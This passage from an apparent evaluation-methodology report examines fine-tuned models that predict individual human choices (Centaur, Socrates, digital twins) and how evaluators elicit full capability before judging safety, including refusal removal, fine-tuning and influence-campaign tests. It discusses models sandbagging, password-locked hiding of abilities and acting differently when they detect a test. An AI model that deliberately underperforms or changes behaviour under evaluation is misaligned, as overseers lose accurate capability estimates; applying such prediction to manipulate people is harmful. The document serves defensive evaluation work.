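In the first row, Centaur's lead over Llama is equivalent to raising the probability assigned to each choice people actually made from 56 to 64 percent. Centaur beat Llama in every experiment and the specialized models in all but one.

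The new story involved magic carpets, while the Psych-101 version involved spaceships searching other planets for treasure. Psych-101 contained games with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. The logic questions were a bigger change, since the researchers had excluded every experiment on logical reasoning from the training data. Centaur also predicted people well in six other kinds of experiment, including moral dilemmas and economic games. The researchers' smaller version, based on Llama 3.1 8B, predicted people less well in unfamiliar experiments, so an evaluator who fine-tunes a small model to save money could underestimate what a large one would do.

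Most of Centaur's gain on new people could come from better predicting how people in general behave in the experiment, rather than how individuals differ. Centaur was fine-tuned on the choices of the other 90 percent of participants in the same task, and the score doesn't subtract the item mean. The specialized models it was compared with also used a single set of parameters for everybody, and might have done better if they had been fitted to each person's early choices. Binz and colleagues say that information about individual differences is neglected in Psych-101, and hope to add age, personality and socioeconomic status so that later models can learn from them.

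### Why the gains don't add up

In their 2026 study of Psych-201, Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on tasks missing from its training data. Its predictions improved by an average effect size of 0.28 (standard error 0.10), so the true average could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.48. They don't name the comparison model beside this figure, but they generally measure effect sizes against the corresponding base model, which for Centaur is Llama 3.1 70B.

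The same study found that base models beat their instruction-tuned versions by 0.11 on average. This figure can't be added to the 0.28 to estimate how far fine-tuning beats an ordinary chat model, because the 0.11 is an average over several model families and the whole collection of experiments, while the 0.28 comes from one model on unfamiliar tasks.

Effect sizes also depend on how much the scores vary. For the new people in Psych-101, Centaur's gain of 0.14 in negative log-likelihood gave an effect size of 0.20, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.70. In experiments with a standard deviation of 0.50, the same gain would give an effect size of 0.28.

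The sum would also mislead someone who planned to fine-tune a chat model. Training it on human choices might undo some of the distortion from post-training, and it could then predict about as well as a fine-tuned base model. An evaluator can check this by running the base model, the chat model and fine-tuned versions of both on the same transcripts.

### Whether Centaur follows changed instructions

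Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University suspected that Centaur had learned statistical shortcuts instead of understanding the tasks. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that they changed the questions to tell the participant to choose option A. Somebody who understood the instruction would pick A every time, but Centaur kept favoring the answers that were correct in the original tasks. Ding compares it to a student who has learned tricks for guessing exam answers without understanding the material.

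If Centaur can't account for a new instruction, it would be much less useful to an attacker. Suppose a fraud ring trains a model on its past calls, and then Maria's bank texts her a warning about the same scam. If the model can't account for the warning because nothing in its training data resembles it, it will wrongly predict how Maria responds to the scam, which is the prediction the ring most needs.

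But the test is ambiguous, because the transcripts still described how people had behaved under the original instructions. If a transcript shows someone repeatedly choosing B after being told to choose A, a good forecaster should expect more B choices, because the participant is evidently ignoring the instruction. The first choice of a session would be a cleaner test, since no earlier choices contradict the new instruction.

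Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science that the critique shifts the burden of proof to Centaur's creators but doesn't refute their broader program. Liu and Ding tested only four tasks, and Centaur still did best with the original text. They also didn't address its success at predicting new people's choices. The creators' later result on unfamiliar Psych-201 tasks is evidence that Centaur learned more than shortcuts specific to its training experiments, though it doesn't test whether the model follows a changed instruction.

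*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* also raises the possibility of a shortcut. This is a serious problem for psychologists, who want to know how people think about the task, but it would matter less to an attacker. If a model predicts Maria's next choice only because people tend to repeat their choices, the prediction is just as useful to the attacker until something changes her habit.

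Ordinary tests can easily miss this kind of failure. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (2026) examined a different method, in which a language model turns descriptions of experiments into numbers and a regression predicts behavior from them. The predictions did well in standard validation but could be badly wrong under new experimental conditions, sometimes reversing the true relationship. An evaluator of a fine-tuned model should therefore hold back whole types of situation from training, as Binz and colleagues did with logical reasoning, and not just a random tenth of the data.

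### Whether Centaur behaves like a participant when run freely

In the tests above, Centaur always saw a real person's choices up to that point, so a bad forecast on one trial did not affect the next. An attacker who practices on a simulated person has to feed the model's own choices back into the transcript. Small errors can then accumulate until the simulation no longer behaves like a real person.

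Binz and colleagues ran Centaur this way in three experiments. In a game with two slot machines, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored the less familiar machine to a similar degree. In the second experiment, some people repeat whatever choice paid off last time, while others work out whether the payoff was a fluke. Centaur's simulated players included both types, and players who mixed the two strategies, in roughly the same proportions as people.

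In the third, the player had to guess what an opponent would do in economic games. Centaur was right 64 percent of the time about human opponents but only 35 percent about an artificial one with similar statistics. People in the original study also found the artificial opponent harder to predict.

These results cover group averages and the mix of strategies. When Centaur runs freely, it plays as a person plausibly might, but nobody has checked whether, given Maria's first 20 moves, it would play the next 50 as she does.

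Other critics have found behavior that no participant would produce. A news story in *Science* (2025) describes complaints that Centaur can recall far too many digits and respond with superhuman reaction times. A language model can copy the digits from its prompt instead of having to remember them as a person would. A simulated victim with perfect recall would be poor practice for any scam that relies on confusing people. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, evaluated Centaur as a synthetic participant. As their title indicates, they don't think it has yet done for psychology what AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, did for biology.

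Much of the remaining criticism is about whether Centaur explains anything. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that the model reproduces the human mix of strategies in the second experiment, but notes that it has no explicit mechanism for the planning that some of those strategies involve. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step toward a unified model of behavior without cognition, and argues that the same approach would fit almost any data with some statistical regularity.

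Marcel Binz, the lead author, largely conceded the point about explanation, telling *The New York Times* (2025) that Centaur does not yet provide a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box." Another researcher told the newspaper that the goal of the field is understanding, not prediction. An attacker's goal is prediction, so a model that predicted Maria's behavior without explaining it would be enough.

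### Predicting answers from demographics

Psychology experiments with slot machines are far from most things a manipulator would want to predict, but political messages and attitudes are closer. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SocSci210, a data set of 2.9 million responses by 400,491 Americans in 210 experiments. In one example, the prompt describes a 42-year-old conservative woman with a high income who reads a headline about Americans' lack of savings. The model must predict how worried she is about the economy on a scale from 1 to 7, and training scores only that answer.

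Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B on 170 of the studies and tested the resulting models, which they call Socrates, on the other 40. They call the original models "base" models, but both were already chat models, so the comparison is between chat models and fine-tuned versions of them.

They also compared two methods of training. The first imitates the recorded answers, as Centaur's training does. The second uses pairs of answers to the same question under the same conditions, one from the person in the prompt and a different one from somebody else. It minimizes

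−ln σ(β[ln(p₁/q₁) − ln(p₂/q₂)])

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the model in training gives to the person's own answer and to the other person's, and q₁ and q₂ are the starting model's probabilities for the same answers. σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. Suppose the starting model gave the person's own answer a probability of 0.2 and the other answer 0.3, and training swaps these. With β = 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.37. The method therefore rewards the model for telling people apart, though the model is given only their demographics.

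| Forecasts for the 40 new studies | Accuracy | Distance from the human distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Guess that treats all answers as equally likely | 61.2 | 0.203 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B chat model | 72.9 | 0.205 |
| The same, trained to imitate answers | 69.5 | 0.151 |
| The same, trained on pairs of answers | 74.0 | 0.181 |
| GPT-4o | 72.9 | 0.174 |

The last column measures how far the predicted answers would have to move, on a scale from 0 to 1, to match the human distribution. The untuned chat model did no better than treating all answers as equally likely. Imitation training reduced the distance to 0.151, not far from the 0.125 between repeated samples of the human answers.

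Imitation training also lowered accuracy on individuals, but this alone doesn't show that the model had less information about them. If people's answers follow a bell curve, guessing the average for everyone misses by 0.80 standard deviations on average, while drawing each guess at random from the correct curve misses by 1.13. A model that learns to vary its answers as people do will therefore lose accuracy unless it also learns who gives which answer.

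Ahn and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuned models had learned to tell people apart by scoring only how far each person's answer was from the average answer to that question. On the new studies, the Qwen model trained on pairs captured 1.83 percent of this variation and the one trained to imitate answers captured 0.73 percent, while GPT-4o-mini captured 1.77 percent without any such training. So the training gave little or no advantage in telling unfamiliar people apart on unfamiliar questions. But Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen, not GPT-4o-mini, so the comparison doesn't show how much Qwen gained or lost from the training.

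Fine-tuning did much more in familiar studies. When Kolluri and colleagues trained Llama on three-quarters of the experimental conditions, such as different messages, and tested it on the rest, the distance between its distribution of answers and the human one fell from 0.219 to 0.077, and accuracy rose from 71.0 to 74.2. Training on about 10 percent of a study's participants gave most of the benefit for the others. A political campaign that has tested ten messages on a few hundred people could use this method to forecast how people would respond to an eleventh. But learning the average answer to a familiar question would also raise accuracy, so these figures don't show that the model learned to tell individuals apart.

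### A model trained on psychological profiles

*Decoding the Human Factor* is more directly about predicting individuals. Yellin, Ezra and colleagues (2026), of OMGene AI Lab, present the "Large Behavioral Model", a version of the Llama 3.1 8B chat model trained on the lab's own data. Their proposed uses include negotiation analysis, strategic foresight and "cognitive security", which usually means protecting people from manipulation.

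The lab planned to recruit 2,500 volunteers, mostly in the United States with a smaller group in Israel. Participants fill in questionnaires and answer questions about some of 55 scenarios, such as broken trust or pressure to bend the rules. Some scenarios are about real events in the person's life and others are hypothetical. The model receives the person's age, sex and up to 74 trait scores, and predicts which option the person picked. The questionnaires cover impulsivity, loneliness, trauma symptoms and alcohol use, so the profiles would be valuable to a manipulator even without a model.

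Yellin and colleagues trained the model on three-quarters of the scenarios and tested it on the rest. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions:

| Traits in the prompt | Large Behavioral Model | Llama 3.1 8B chat model | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48.0 | 42.7 | 46.4 |
| 10 | 56.4 | 42.4 | 46.8 |
| 20 | 62.2 | 42.7 | 46.0 |
| 74 | 62.8 | 42.7 | 46.8 |

The trained model was about as good as Claude, a far larger model, when both were given five traits, and 16 points better when they were given 20, because Claude made no use of the additional traits. If this result holds up, an evaluator who gave Claude a detailed profile would greatly underestimate what a much smaller fine-tuned model could do with the same profile. The result would also fit the finding that a ridge regression made much better use of people's survey records than a language model did.

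However, Yellin and colleagues held back scenarios from training but don't report holding back people. The model may therefore have trained on the same participants' answers to other scenarios, in which case it could identify a participant from a profile and predict from that person's other answers. More traits would make participants easier to identify. Someone who already had Maria's answers to 40 similar questions could use this method, but it wouldn't work on a stranger whose traits they had merely bought or guessed.

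Some prompts also give away part of the answer. In one published example, the prompt includes the participant's reply to a question about what information they chose to conceal, and the model must predict whether they disclosed or concealed it. Claude was given the same hints, but only the fine-tuned model had been trained on prompts that contained them. The hints can't explain why the fine-tuned model's accuracy rises with the number of traits.

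The paper also reports no score for always choosing the most common answer. Random guessing would be right about 20 percent of the time, but some answers were much more common than others. With five traits, the untuned Llama was right 42 percent of the time overall but only 24 percent when each answer option counted equally, so knowing which answers are popular evidently raises overall accuracy a lot. The participants reported their own behavior, which may differ from what they did or would do.

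### Digital twins that got worse at individuals

Ahn and colleagues also compared two fine-tuned digital twins with their untuned versions, using a score that separates the person from the average. For the first, Peng and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reproduce participants' answers in Twin-2K-500 and tested it on the same people in new studies. For the second, Toubia and colleagues lightly trained GPT-4.1-mini on 500 participants' records. The first row below gives the person-by-item signal, which is a person's stable leanings on particular questions, in percentage points of the variation in people's deviations from the average.

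| | GPT-4.1 before | GPT-4.1 after | GPT-4.1-mini before | GPT-4.1-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person-by-item signal captured | 4.31 | 1.71 | 5.67 | 0.52 |
| Correlation between predicted and human item means | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Average error on item means (0–100 scale) | 8.6 | 20.3 | 11.5 | 11.8 |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini had captured little about individuals before fine-tuning. Afterward, GPT-4.1 had lost more than half of that, and GPT-4.1-mini nearly all of it. Both losses are far too large to be due to chance. The typical spread of GPT-4.1's predictions rose from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread, but the added variation did not match the real differences between people. Measuring only how varied the answers were would therefore have given the false impression that the twins had become more lifelike.

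The predictions of averages got worse too, which suggests a more general problem. Peng and colleagues reported that their fine-tuned model followed instructions less well. Toubia and colleagues don't say which loss function they used or which participants they trained on. Better training might have avoided these declines, so the two attempts don't establish how well fine-tuning can work. An evaluator therefore can't conclude from one fine-tuned model's poor score that the ability is absent.

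### What the model learns about each person

Fine-tuning has improved forecasts of how groups respond, especially in familiar experiments. It has also improved Centaur's forecasts for people and several kinds of task that were not in its training data. Nobody has convincingly shown that it helps a model predict how a new person will differ from others in a new situation. In the tests that isolate this ability, fine-tuning made both digital twins worse and did not clearly improve Socrates. The favorable results come from Yellin and colleagues and from Ye and colleagues, but their accuracy figures don't show how much of the accuracy came from predicting common answers.

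The training data may explain part of this pattern. SocSci210 describes each person only by demographics, which give little information about how that person differs from others of the same age and background. The twins had hundreds of answers per person, but most were to questions unrelated to those in the test. Centaur was trained on long runs of similar choices by the same person. Records of this kind are the most likely to teach a model how to use a person's history, and gambling apps and online shops collect them. But Centaur's published scores don't separate how well it predicts a particular person from how well it predicts the average person.

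Researchers could fill this gap with data they already have. In experiments where many people faced the same problems, they could subtract the average choice on each problem. They could then check whether Centaur predicts the remaining differences among new participants better than Llama does. If it does, tests of released models miss some ability to predict individuals that fine-tuning can add for a few hundred dollars of computing.

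## Drawing out a model's full ability before calling it safe

A low score on predicting individual behavior is evidence of safety only if the evaluator tried about as hard as a plausible attacker would to get accurate predictions, using a version of the model the attacker could obtain.

### What evaluators try before accepting a low score

METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published guidelines for deciding when to accept a model's failure as evidence that it lacks an ability. The evaluator divides the tasks into a development set for practice and a test set for the final score, then runs the model on the development set and works out why it fails.

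Some failures, such as refusals or a bug that cuts off part of the instructions, have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. METR calls these failures spurious, and the evaluator fixes them even during the final test or counts those attempts as successes. Failures with no obvious fix, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult concept, count against the model once the evaluator has made an honest attempt to fix them on the development set. METR also describes "tradeoffs", where a fix that helps on one kind of task would hurt on another. For example, checking every step may prevent mistakes on some tasks but use up the model's budget on a long one. The evaluator can correct these failures during the test, or try to fix them on the development set and accept any that remain.

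If a model has several versions, METR recommends testing the one that performs best. It also lists warning signs, such as failures on easy tasks or a much higher score on the development set than on the test set. At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and ideally another team checks this by trying to improve it. METR calls these recommendations informed guesses, because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

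*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a checklist that the institute's teams use. An experiment needs a baseline, a pilot study and a check that test answers haven't leaked into the training data. Researchers report failed attempts as well as successful ones, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved a model as much as multiplying its training computation by 5 to 20 would have.

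How hard testers should try to draw out a model's ability depends on the attacker. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, recommends in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that testers match what relevant attackers would realistically achieve, given their resources and alternatives. It also recommends leaving room for better techniques, since people often discover new ways to use a model in the months after its release. A developer can set a date after which it will repeat the test.

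The European Union has a similar standard in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to a small number of providers of the most advanced models. Companies that sign must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. They must also give evaluators adequate access, which can include the version with the fewest safety measures and the model's logits, the raw scores that it turns into token probabilities. The chapter gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most tests.

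Access to logits is especially useful for testing how well a model predicts people, because the evaluator can directly calculate the probability the model assigns to each choice. The chapter's appendix on model evaluations gives a "helpful-only" model, which developers have trained to be useful but not to refuse harmful requests, as an example of the version with the fewest safety measures. The appendix doesn't mention base models, though an evaluator could argue that a base model fits that description.

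Outsiders often can't tell how hard a developer tried to draw out a model's abilities. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined developers' reports on recent models, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the reports gave full details of how the testers elicited the model's abilities or specified concretely what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator: Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reports with the Code's standard. Some of its findings were specific, such as flexible limits on how much text a model could produce during cybersecurity tests. But even a detailed account of a biology test is little evidence of how well the same testers would elicit forecasts of human choices.

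### How OpenAI tested a model at its most dangerous

OpenAI made an unusually thorough attempt at elicitation before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. It reasoned in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that tests of an open-weight model should cover the ways a malicious user could feasibly modify it, including fine-tuning. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with the larger model.

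The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they trained the model further with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which reward a model for successful answers. In one round, they rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero while maintaining its abilities. In other rounds, they trained it to answer biology questions using a web browser, and to solve 264 hacking challenges using a browser and a command line.

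The training made a large difference in biology. On a set of free-response questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained version beat the human expert baseline. But the trained version fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Overall, it did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level, though it matched o3 in separate tests by the nonprofit SecureBio.

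In hacking, the gains were within the margin of error. The original model never refused these tasks, so removing refusals couldn't help, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4 percent of attempts. In simulated computer networks, every version failed completely unless the researchers gave it hints. They also tried having the model imitate successful solutions and choose among several next steps, but no such method added more than four percentage points. The model mostly failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too early. OpenAI had already trained it extensively in such general skills, so Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that more hacking practice added little.

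The 2025 scores are long out of date, since 2026 models are far better at hacking. Wallace and colleagues also note that they used little training data and simple software tools, and didn't train the competing open-weight models in the same way. Their comparisons may therefore have underestimated what an attacker could already do with those models.

None of the study's tests measured how well the model predicts people. OpenAI's safety framework at the time tracked biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement, and the study covered the first two. A similar study of individual prediction might get different results. Removing refusals and adding a browser account for much of the gain in biology, but neither would obviously help a model predict whether a particular person will accept an offer. Training on human choices might help more than the hacking practice did, because developers probably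 haven't already trained their models heavily to predict such choices. Centaur's improvement over Llama, for example, came from this kind of training.

### Who can use which version

A test of the chat model alone is reasonable if the only plausible attackers are people who use the chatbot. Others can do more:

| Who | What they can use | What the evaluator should test |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot user | The chat model's written answers | The chat model with good prompts and the person's records |
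| Customer with fine-tuning access | The chat model, trained further on the customer's data | The chat model fine-tuned on human choices |
| Anyone, if the model is open-weight | Every released version, with full control over prompts and training | Every released version, before and after fine-tuning |
| Developer's staff | Every version, including the base model | Base and chat models, before and after fine-tuning |
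| Someone who steals the parameters | Whichever versions they stole | The same as for staff |

A company that offers fine-tuning can screen customers' data for obviously harmful material, but a record of who accepted which offer looks like ordinary business data. A thief might get only the chat model, since that version runs on the servers customers use, but the base model could be easier to steal if the developer keeps it on a poorly protected computer. The EU Code requires companies to keep a secure register of every device that stores unreleased parameters and to encrypt those parameters in storage. These requirements should cover base models too.

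The versions also differ in what the attacker must already have. CSIS recommends comparing what novices, experts, organizations and states can each do with and without the model. A chatbot user with ten years of Maria's messages may predict her better than a thief who has the base model but no records of her.

Open-weight releases don't always include a base model. Shapira and colleagues found base models in the Gemma, Falcon, DeepSeek and SmolLM families, among others, but OpenAI released only the post-trained version of gpt-oss. Without the base model, people can still train the chat model on human choices, which may reverse much of what post-training changed.

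Developers of closed models publish system cards, which describe a model and its tests and can cover several versions of it. Anthropic tested a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 for its ability to run an online influence campaign by itself. The helpful-only version remained well below the level needed to do this, and the fully trained version refused. Anthropic also used a helpful-only version in the influence-campaign test for Claude Mythos 5.1. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also has a section on malicious influence campaigns.

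An evaluator also has to ask what differs between two versions of a model. Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anybody can use Fable, while organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. Comparing the two could show how much the safeguards block, but not how post-training changed the model's forecasts, because both versions have been post-trained.

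A model running an influence campaign also has to write posts, manage accounts and carry out a long plan. It could fail at any of these even if it predicts individuals well, or succeed without predicting them by sending everyone the same message. According to the Frontier Model Forum, dangerous-capability tests usually cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and some developers also test for deception and attempts to undermine human control. The Forum's list doesn't include predicting particular people. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a later Forum report, covers cyberattacks in more detail.

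### Why removing refusals may not be enough

Evaluators usually assume that post-training makes a model more capable and then hides some of its abilities by training it to refuse. Even attackers with few resources can get around refusals, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping versions of the model that rarely refuse, and possibly training them further in the ability of concern.

Testing a helpful-only version works for a chemistry question that the chat model could answer but refuses to. It may not work for forecasts of people, because the chat model can answer and still be wrong. The chat models in Shapira and colleagues' main comparisons didn't refuse, but base models still predicted people's choices better in longer games. A helpful-only version has been through most of the same post-training as the chat model, so it may make the same mistakes.

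Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains when training a model to be helpful-only should stop it from holding back. If a model holds back on harmful tasks in general, the training will probably include some of those tasks and reward the model for doing them properly. This works only if holding back lowers the reward. Developers who train a model to be helpful don't normally check its forecasts against what people later did, so the training doesn't penalize a flattering view of human behavior.

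Redwood also lists imitating humans among the things that can make a model underperform; a model that copies how people solve a problem may miss a better method that only a computer could use. But when the task is to predict people, the evaluator wants the model to copy them.

Comparing models by their general ability is also risky here. A developer may conclude that a new model is safe because it scores lower on standard tests than a model already judged safe, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment. That makes sense for abilities that improve along with science and math, but a base model can be worse than its chat version at math and better at predicting how people bargain. The EU Code lets companies skip outside evaluation for models that are no more capable than a safe one, but the comparison must include tests specific to the risk. Somebody would first have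 to build such a test for individual prediction.

If a short instruction or a little training fixes a chat model's mistaken forecasts on every kind of choice, METR would class them as spurious failures. But Shapira and colleagues found that chat models did better in one-shot games and base models did better in longer ones. This looks more like a tradeoff, since a fix that makes the chat model expect more grudges and bluffing could worsen its forecasts of first encounters. The evaluator could use whichever version did better on each kind of choice in the development set, as an attacker could.

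Elicitation is easier in one way when the task is predicting human choices. Redwood warns that training a model on human demonstrations may not bring out its full ability, because the model may be able to outperform the demonstrators. Training a model to predict what a person chose avoids this problem, because the recorded choice is by definition the right answer.

Developers could also test the base model cheaply while they are building it. The Frontier Model Forum describes measuring perplexity on specialized texts during training. Perplexity is another way of expressing the negative log-likelihood:

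perplexity = exp(average negative log-likelihood)

A developer that already runs biology papers through unfinished models could also run transcripts of human choices through them and measure the perplexity, which is 2 for a coin flip between two options. It would then have a score for the base model before post-training, and could see whether each later stage improved or worsened that score.

### A worked test plan

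Here is how an evaluator might test a model's ability to predict individuals. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The evaluator recruits 1,300 volunteers, who each accept or reject the same 100 offers, such as discounts, small bets and subscriptions, for real money. The evaluator uses the choices of 1,000 volunteers for training, 100 for development and 200 for the final test. The development and test groups also respond to 20 requests for loans, which the training group never sees. The evaluator scores only the forecasts for these requests, so the model has to predict how new people will respond to a new kind of situation.

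Each person's answer to an item deviates from that item's mean, and the score is the percentage of the variation in these deviations that the forecasts capture, as in the work of Ahn and colleagues. The test group answers the loan requests again two weeks later, which gives a test-retest ceiling of 50 percent. A simple baseline forecast, that people who accepted more of the 100 offers will also agree to more of the loans, scores 9 percent.

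The evaluator first describes a person to the chat model and asks for a forecast, as an ordinary user would. The evaluator then gives the base model a prompt that ends just where the person's decision would appear. Next, both models receive the person's 100 earlier choices as examples. Finally, the evaluator fine-tunes copies of both models on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 choices from 10, 100 and 1,000 people, respectively. These copies also receive the earlier choices of the person they are predicting.

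At each step, the evaluator tries several prompts on the development group. The chat model gets to write out percentages, with and without thinking first, and the evaluator also reads its probabilities directly. Suppose these are the best scores on the development group:

| What the model has | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the person | 3% | 4% |
| The person's 100 earlier choices as well | 8% | 12% |
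| Fine-tuning on 1,000 choices as well | 11% | 13% |
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 choices as well | 15% | 17% |
| Fine-tuning on 100,000 choices as well | 20% | 21% |

An evaluator who stopped after testing the chat model with examples would conclude that it was no better than the simple baseline, since it scored 8 percent and the baseline scored 9. The fine-tuned base model is more than twice as good. Choosing a base model over a chat model matters most to someone with little training data, because the gap between them shrinks from 4 points before fine-tuning to 1 point after training on 100,000 choices. If real results looked like this, withholding the base model would do little to stop a company with a large customer database.

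The evaluator then runs the best version once on the test group. It scores 20 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 17 to 23 percent. A slight drop from the 21 percent on the development group is normal, because choosing the best of many attempts tends to favor one whose score was partly luck. The evaluator reports the 20 percent as the best held-out score.

The slope shows how much more data would help. For the base model, it is

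(21 − 13) ÷ log₁₀(100,000 ÷ 1,000) = 8 ÷ 2 = 4

so each tenfold increase in training data adds 4 points. An attacker with a million choices might therefore reach 24 percent, if the trend continued. It can't continue forever, because of the test-retest ceiling, but nothing in these results suggests that it is about to stop. If the score had instead been the same at 10,000 and 100,000 choices, the evaluator would have less reason to worry about attackers with more data.

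The safety margin allows for what the evaluator didn't try or couldn't measure. Suppose the evaluator adds 4 points for an attacker with ten times as much data, 3 points for the uncertainty in the test score, and 2 points because a second team improved the development score by that much in a month:

20 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 29

If the evaluator had decided beforehand that a score of 25 would be dangerous, the measured 20 would be below the limit but the adjusted 29 would be above it, so the evaluator couldn't call the model safe. Adding all three allowances is cautious, since they may not all be needed at once, and a developer might reasonably argue for less. But the developer and evaluator would then be arguing about stated numbers instead of a general feeling that the testers had tried hard enough.

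The plan needs a separate conclusion for each kind of attacker. On these results, a chatbot user who has Maria's past choices can expect to score about 8 percent, and a customer who can fine-tune the chat model on 100,000 choices can expect about 20 percent. Someone whose training data includes past loan requests might do much better than either, because the model would already have seen the kind of offer Maria is responding to. The evaluator could test this by moving some of the loan requests into the training data.

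### How poor elicitation would show up in the results

A disappointing score usually comes with signs of what went wrong:

| Problem | What the evaluator would see |
|---|---|
| The chat model refuses | Missing forecasts, and a jump in score with a helpful-only version |
| The prompt doesn't suit the base model | Little probability on "accept" and "reject" |
| The software cuts off the person's history | A score that stops rising after a certain number of past choices |
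| The model doesn't use the history | Almost the same score after swapping two people's histories |
| The model is too sure of itself | A poor negative log-likelihood, even though the model ranks people well |
| The forecasts run backward | A negative correlation with people's choices |
| Fine-tuning goes wrong | A lower score than before, often with worse forecasts of the item means |
| The training data is too small | A score that is still rising with the largest training set |
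| The model holds back on purpose | A large jump in score after very little training |

The score in the worked example is a squared correlation. Squaring removes the minus sign, so forecasts that ran opposite to people's actual behavior would look good. The evaluator has to check the sign first, but should still count such forecasts as an ability, since an attacker could reverse them.

Overconfidence is also easy to correct. The evaluator can pull every forecast toward 50 percent by the same rule, using a number T chosen on the development group:

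new p = p^(1/T) ÷ [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)]

With T = 2, a forecast of 90 percent becomes 75 percent. If 75 percent of people accept, this lowers the expected negative log-likelihood from 0.65 to 0.56. The correction doesn't change how the model ranks people, so it can't help the model tell who is more likely to accept. If a base model still does better than the corrected model, confidence doesn't fully explain its advantage.

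The hardest problem to identify is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tested ways to bring out the ability without it. Fine-tuning worked best. In the worked example, a jump from 8 to 18 percent after training on only ten people's choices would be suspicious, because ten people seem too few to teach a model that much. But the same jump could occur if a little training undid a distortion from post-training. An evaluator who only wants to know what an attacker could achieve doesn't need to distinguish the two explanations, since the attacker could do the same training.

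A model is more likely to hold back if it can tell that it is taking a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of transcripts from automated behavior audits, the model showed internal signs of treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema argues that the card doesn't show how this awareness changed the model's behavior, so the figure isn't evidence of sandbagging. It is still a reason to include fine-tuning even when a chat model seems to cooperate.

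Redwood suggests looking for breaks in the pattern of scores across models or tasks, since a model that holds back on a single task would have to keep its score believable. Such breaks are easier to spot in math, where testers know roughly which problems are harder. Nobody has a comparable baseline for how well successive models should predict individuals, so a suspiciously low score might not stand out. Running the same test on base models and older models would start to build that baseline.

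## Testing whether better prediction gives more influence

Predicting Maria a little better helps an attacker only if it makes her behavior easier to change. Researchers have run many trials of AI persuasion since 2024, but most compare an AI with a human, or one set of instructions with another. Few vary the information the AI has about the person it is talking to.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

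A fundraising experiment could answer the question. Researchers would collect records about thousands of people and have a model forecast which of 20 appeals would bring in the most money from each of them. One AI persuader would then talk to everybody, with the same instructions and the same limits on time and message length. A random draw would decide which forecast the persuader gets:

| Group | Appeal the persuader uses |
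|---|---|
| Own forecast | The one that should work best on this person |
| Stranger's forecast | The one that should work best on another participant, picked at random |
| Average forecast | The one that should work best on people in general |

The outcome would be how much of their own money people give.

Comparing a person's own forecast with the average one shows how much individual prediction helps an attacker, since anyone can find the best general appeal by trying a few on a sample. Using a stranger's forecast, like shuffling predictions among participants, checks whether the benefit comes from the prediction itself. A persuader that receives a profile may do better just because the instruction to use it makes the model warmer or more attentive, and a stranger's profile would have the same effect.

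To connect the result with test scores, the researchers could take forecasts from a chat model, its base model and a fine-tuned version, and give each set to the same persuader. They could then plot donations against each forecaster's score on individual prediction. If the line is flat, forecasts from higher-scoring models give the persuader no more influence, at least over donations.

Such a trial would have to be large. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference, each group needs roughly

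n = 16 p(1 − p) ÷ d²

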